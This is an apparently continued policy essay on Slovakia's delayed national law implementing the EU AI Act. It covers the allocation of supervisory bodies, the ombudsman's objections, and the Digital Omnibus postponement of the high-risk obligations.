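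In its December 2025 vision for AI, MIRRI moved the target and said it expected the law to take effect by the end of 2026 and the sandbox to be fully working by the end of 2027. In early 2026 a broader draft followed that covered EU rules on data as well as AI. Štefánek wrote at about that time that the law was in "the last phase" of its creation, but six months later it still had not reached the cabinet.

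The government's planning probably added to the delay. On 18 June 2026 Štefánek told the ITAPA conference that he wanted to submit the law to the government together with a national AI strategy. The slides, *Národná stratégia pre umelú inteligenciu (NAIS)* (Štefánek and Fitoš, 2026), also state that Slovakia is not obliged to adopt such a strategy. It was odd to tie a law already ten months overdue to an optional document that 13 co-authors were still revising.

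In mid-August the bill went to the Legislative Council, which checks the government's draft laws, according to Teraz.sk's *MIRRI* (2026). On 26 August Teraz.sk's *Vláda* (2026) reported that the government planned for MIRRI to coordinate AI supervision and for the law to take effect on 1 January 2027. There appears to be no report of parliament passing the bill by early December 2026. A Slovak bill normally needs three readings and the president's signature, so the January date looks hard to meet.

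Without the national law, Slovakia lacks the rules it needs to impose the Act's penalties, even for the parts of the Act that already apply. For example, if the Slovak firm sold its webcam feature for inferring employees' feelings, it would break a ban that has been in force since February 2025.

### Who would supervise what

The 2025 draft gave MIRRI the main responsibility and left specialised areas to existing regulators. The National Security Authority would cover cybersecurity, and the Office for Personal Data Protection personal data. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Slovakia*, a law firm's guide, also lists the Slovak Trade Inspection, which leads market surveillance for consumer products.

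Splitting the work this way saves money, because these bodies already have inspectors and know their sectors. But one product can also fall under several of them. MIRRI would presumably check whether the CV tool met the high-risk requirements, while the data protection office could investigate its use of applicants' data and the National Security Authority could deal with a security failure. The single contact point is therefore useful in practice, because the firm would need to know whom to ask first.

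A central regulator is the obvious alternative. MIRRI had commissioned a policy proposal that included a study of a central authority for digital markets, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. The early 2026 draft moved partly towards a central regulator by naming an Office for Digital Integrity as the market surveillance authority.

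The ombudsman (Verejný ochranca práv) raised serious objections to that draft in *Pripomienky verejného ochrancu práv k návrhu zákona o umelej inteligencii* (2026). In November 2024 Slovakia had notified the Commission that the ombudsman and the data protection office would protect fundamental rights under the Act, which lets such bodies demand documents about high-risk systems. Nobody had discussed this with the ombudsman beforehand. The ombudsman's powers cover public authorities but not private companies, courts, prosecutors or police investigators, so they exclude much of the high-risk list, including banking and insurance. The ombudsman could not help an applicant whom the CV tool rejected at a private employer.

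The draft did not explain how the ombudsman should work with the market surveillance authority, or what would happen if that authority violated somebody's rights. It also provided no staff or money for the new task. The ombudsman warned that the protection would then exist only formally, and suggested involving the national human rights centre and the commissioners for children and for people with disabilities. Slovakia had met an EU deadline by naming a body without the powers or staff for the job, which is the kind of problem the Board discussed in March 2025.

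MIRRI's central role also creates a potential conflict of interest. Under its vision, the ministry would coordinate state purchases of AI and adapt language models for public administration, so it would supervise a market in which it is a major customer and perhaps a developer. The Act requires national authorities to work independently and without bias. A ministry can meet that requirement by separating its inspectors from its project managers, but this is harder when both groups are small.

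In September 2026 the association of Slovak municipalities, ZMOS, said that AI raised new questions of responsibility, protection and human control, and its chairman argued that a single separate law could not deal with them, according to Teraz.sk's *ZMOS* (2026). He has a point, because a law that names the regulators doesn't provide small municipalities with the staff to meet the AI Act's requirements. Slovakia has almost 2,900 municipalities, most with fewer than 1,000 inhabitants. If one of them uses AI to help decide who gets a social benefit, the Act will require it to assign trained people to oversee the system and to assess the effect on fundamental rights.

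The government has also sent mixed signals about how strict it wants to be. In his AmCham article, Štefánek called the Act "a blueprint for trust" and argued that a clear and predictable framework would give Slovak companies a head start. His June slides, however, propose that companies using low- and medium-risk AI should avoid any contact with the regulator. The Act already works this way for the spam filter, but it has no "medium-risk" category, and a firm unsure whether its product is high-risk may need to ask the regulator. On 13 November 2026, Prime Minister Robert Fico took a harder line, saying that AI must be strictly regulated, as Teraz.sk's *Fico* (2026) reported.

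### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply before Slovakia had its law. Under the original timetable, described by epravo.cz, they would have applied from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The start would depend on when standards and other support were ready, but the rules would apply by a final date at the latest.

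The finished law instead sets fixed start dates for the high-risk duties: 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 16 months later than planned, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, a year later than planned. The Council had backed a delay to the same two months in its position of 13 March 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *Ireland Sets August 2026 Deadline for National AI Office* (2026). The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to a text from the Council of the EU (2026), and by 27 July the changes were part of the Act. Companies therefore got legal confirmation of the delay only weeks before the old rules would have applied.

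The Omnibus also gave states until August 2027 to set up a sandbox and extended some of the Act's concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones. It gave the AI Office more responsibility for AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which takes some work away from national authorities. The legislators added a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

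Slovakia was one of 21 governments that sent written comments on the second draft, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Seven of them began with general remarks on the proposal. Slovakia commented only on individual provisions, although in 2021 it had questioned the legal basis of the entire Act.

In the general remarks, Denmark welcomed definite deadlines and wanted the Commission's guidance on high-risk systems at least six months before the rules applied. Ireland also preferred fixed dates. It asked the others to consider a German idea to give states more time to set up national supervision, or a pause before the Commission could take them to court, which would have helped latecomers such as Slovakia. Finland opposed additions such as the new ban because they could delay the Omnibus until just before August 2026 and leave companies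 with too little notice.

### Was the delay justified?

The draft Omnibus gave two main reasons for postponement: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the system for assessing products. The first is a good reason, because without harmonised standards the Slovak firm would have to decide for itself how much bias testing is enough for a CV tool, and pay lawyers to defend its answer. Late notified bodies are a bigger problem for products that need an outside assessment, because a manufacturer can't legally sell them without one. In 2022, Slovakia and its four allies had asked for a contingency plan for this situation, and the Omnibus became an improvised version of it.

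The lateness of national authorities is a weaker reason to postpone the duties. Governments had themselves agreed to the August 2025 deadline, and postponement rewards the states that did least to meet it. It also penalises companies that prepared on time, which must now compete for longer with companies that did not.

The delay affects the public for longer than 16 months, because the high-risk rules generally do not cover systems already on the market when they start to apply, unless the maker later changes the design significantly. If the Slovak firm releases its CV tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it may avoid the requirements for years, while a competitor that launches a month later has to meet all of them. Data protection and anti-discrimination law would still protect applicants, but applicants usually have to notice the problem and complain.

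On balance the delay was defensible, mainly because the standards were missing and rules that nobody can explain or enforce protect people very little. Fixed dates were also better than the Commission's conditional ones because companies can plan for them, but the same problem will recur if the standards are not ready by December 2027. The delay also helps Slovakia. If its law takes effect in January 2027, the new supervisors will have 11 months to hire people and learn the work before the main high-risk duties begin.

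Čorba's published remarks don't address the Slovak law or the Omnibus. His closest comment on implementation is the point about national choices in his 2024 article with OECD colleagues, but that article was about the OECD's non-binding principles.

At the OECD's competition hearing, Čorba described an uneven spread of skills, though he has not discussed small states directly. This unevenness limits who can supervise AI as well as who can build it, because a regulator in Bratislava has to recruit from the same small pool of engineers as the companies it inspects, usually on a lower salary.
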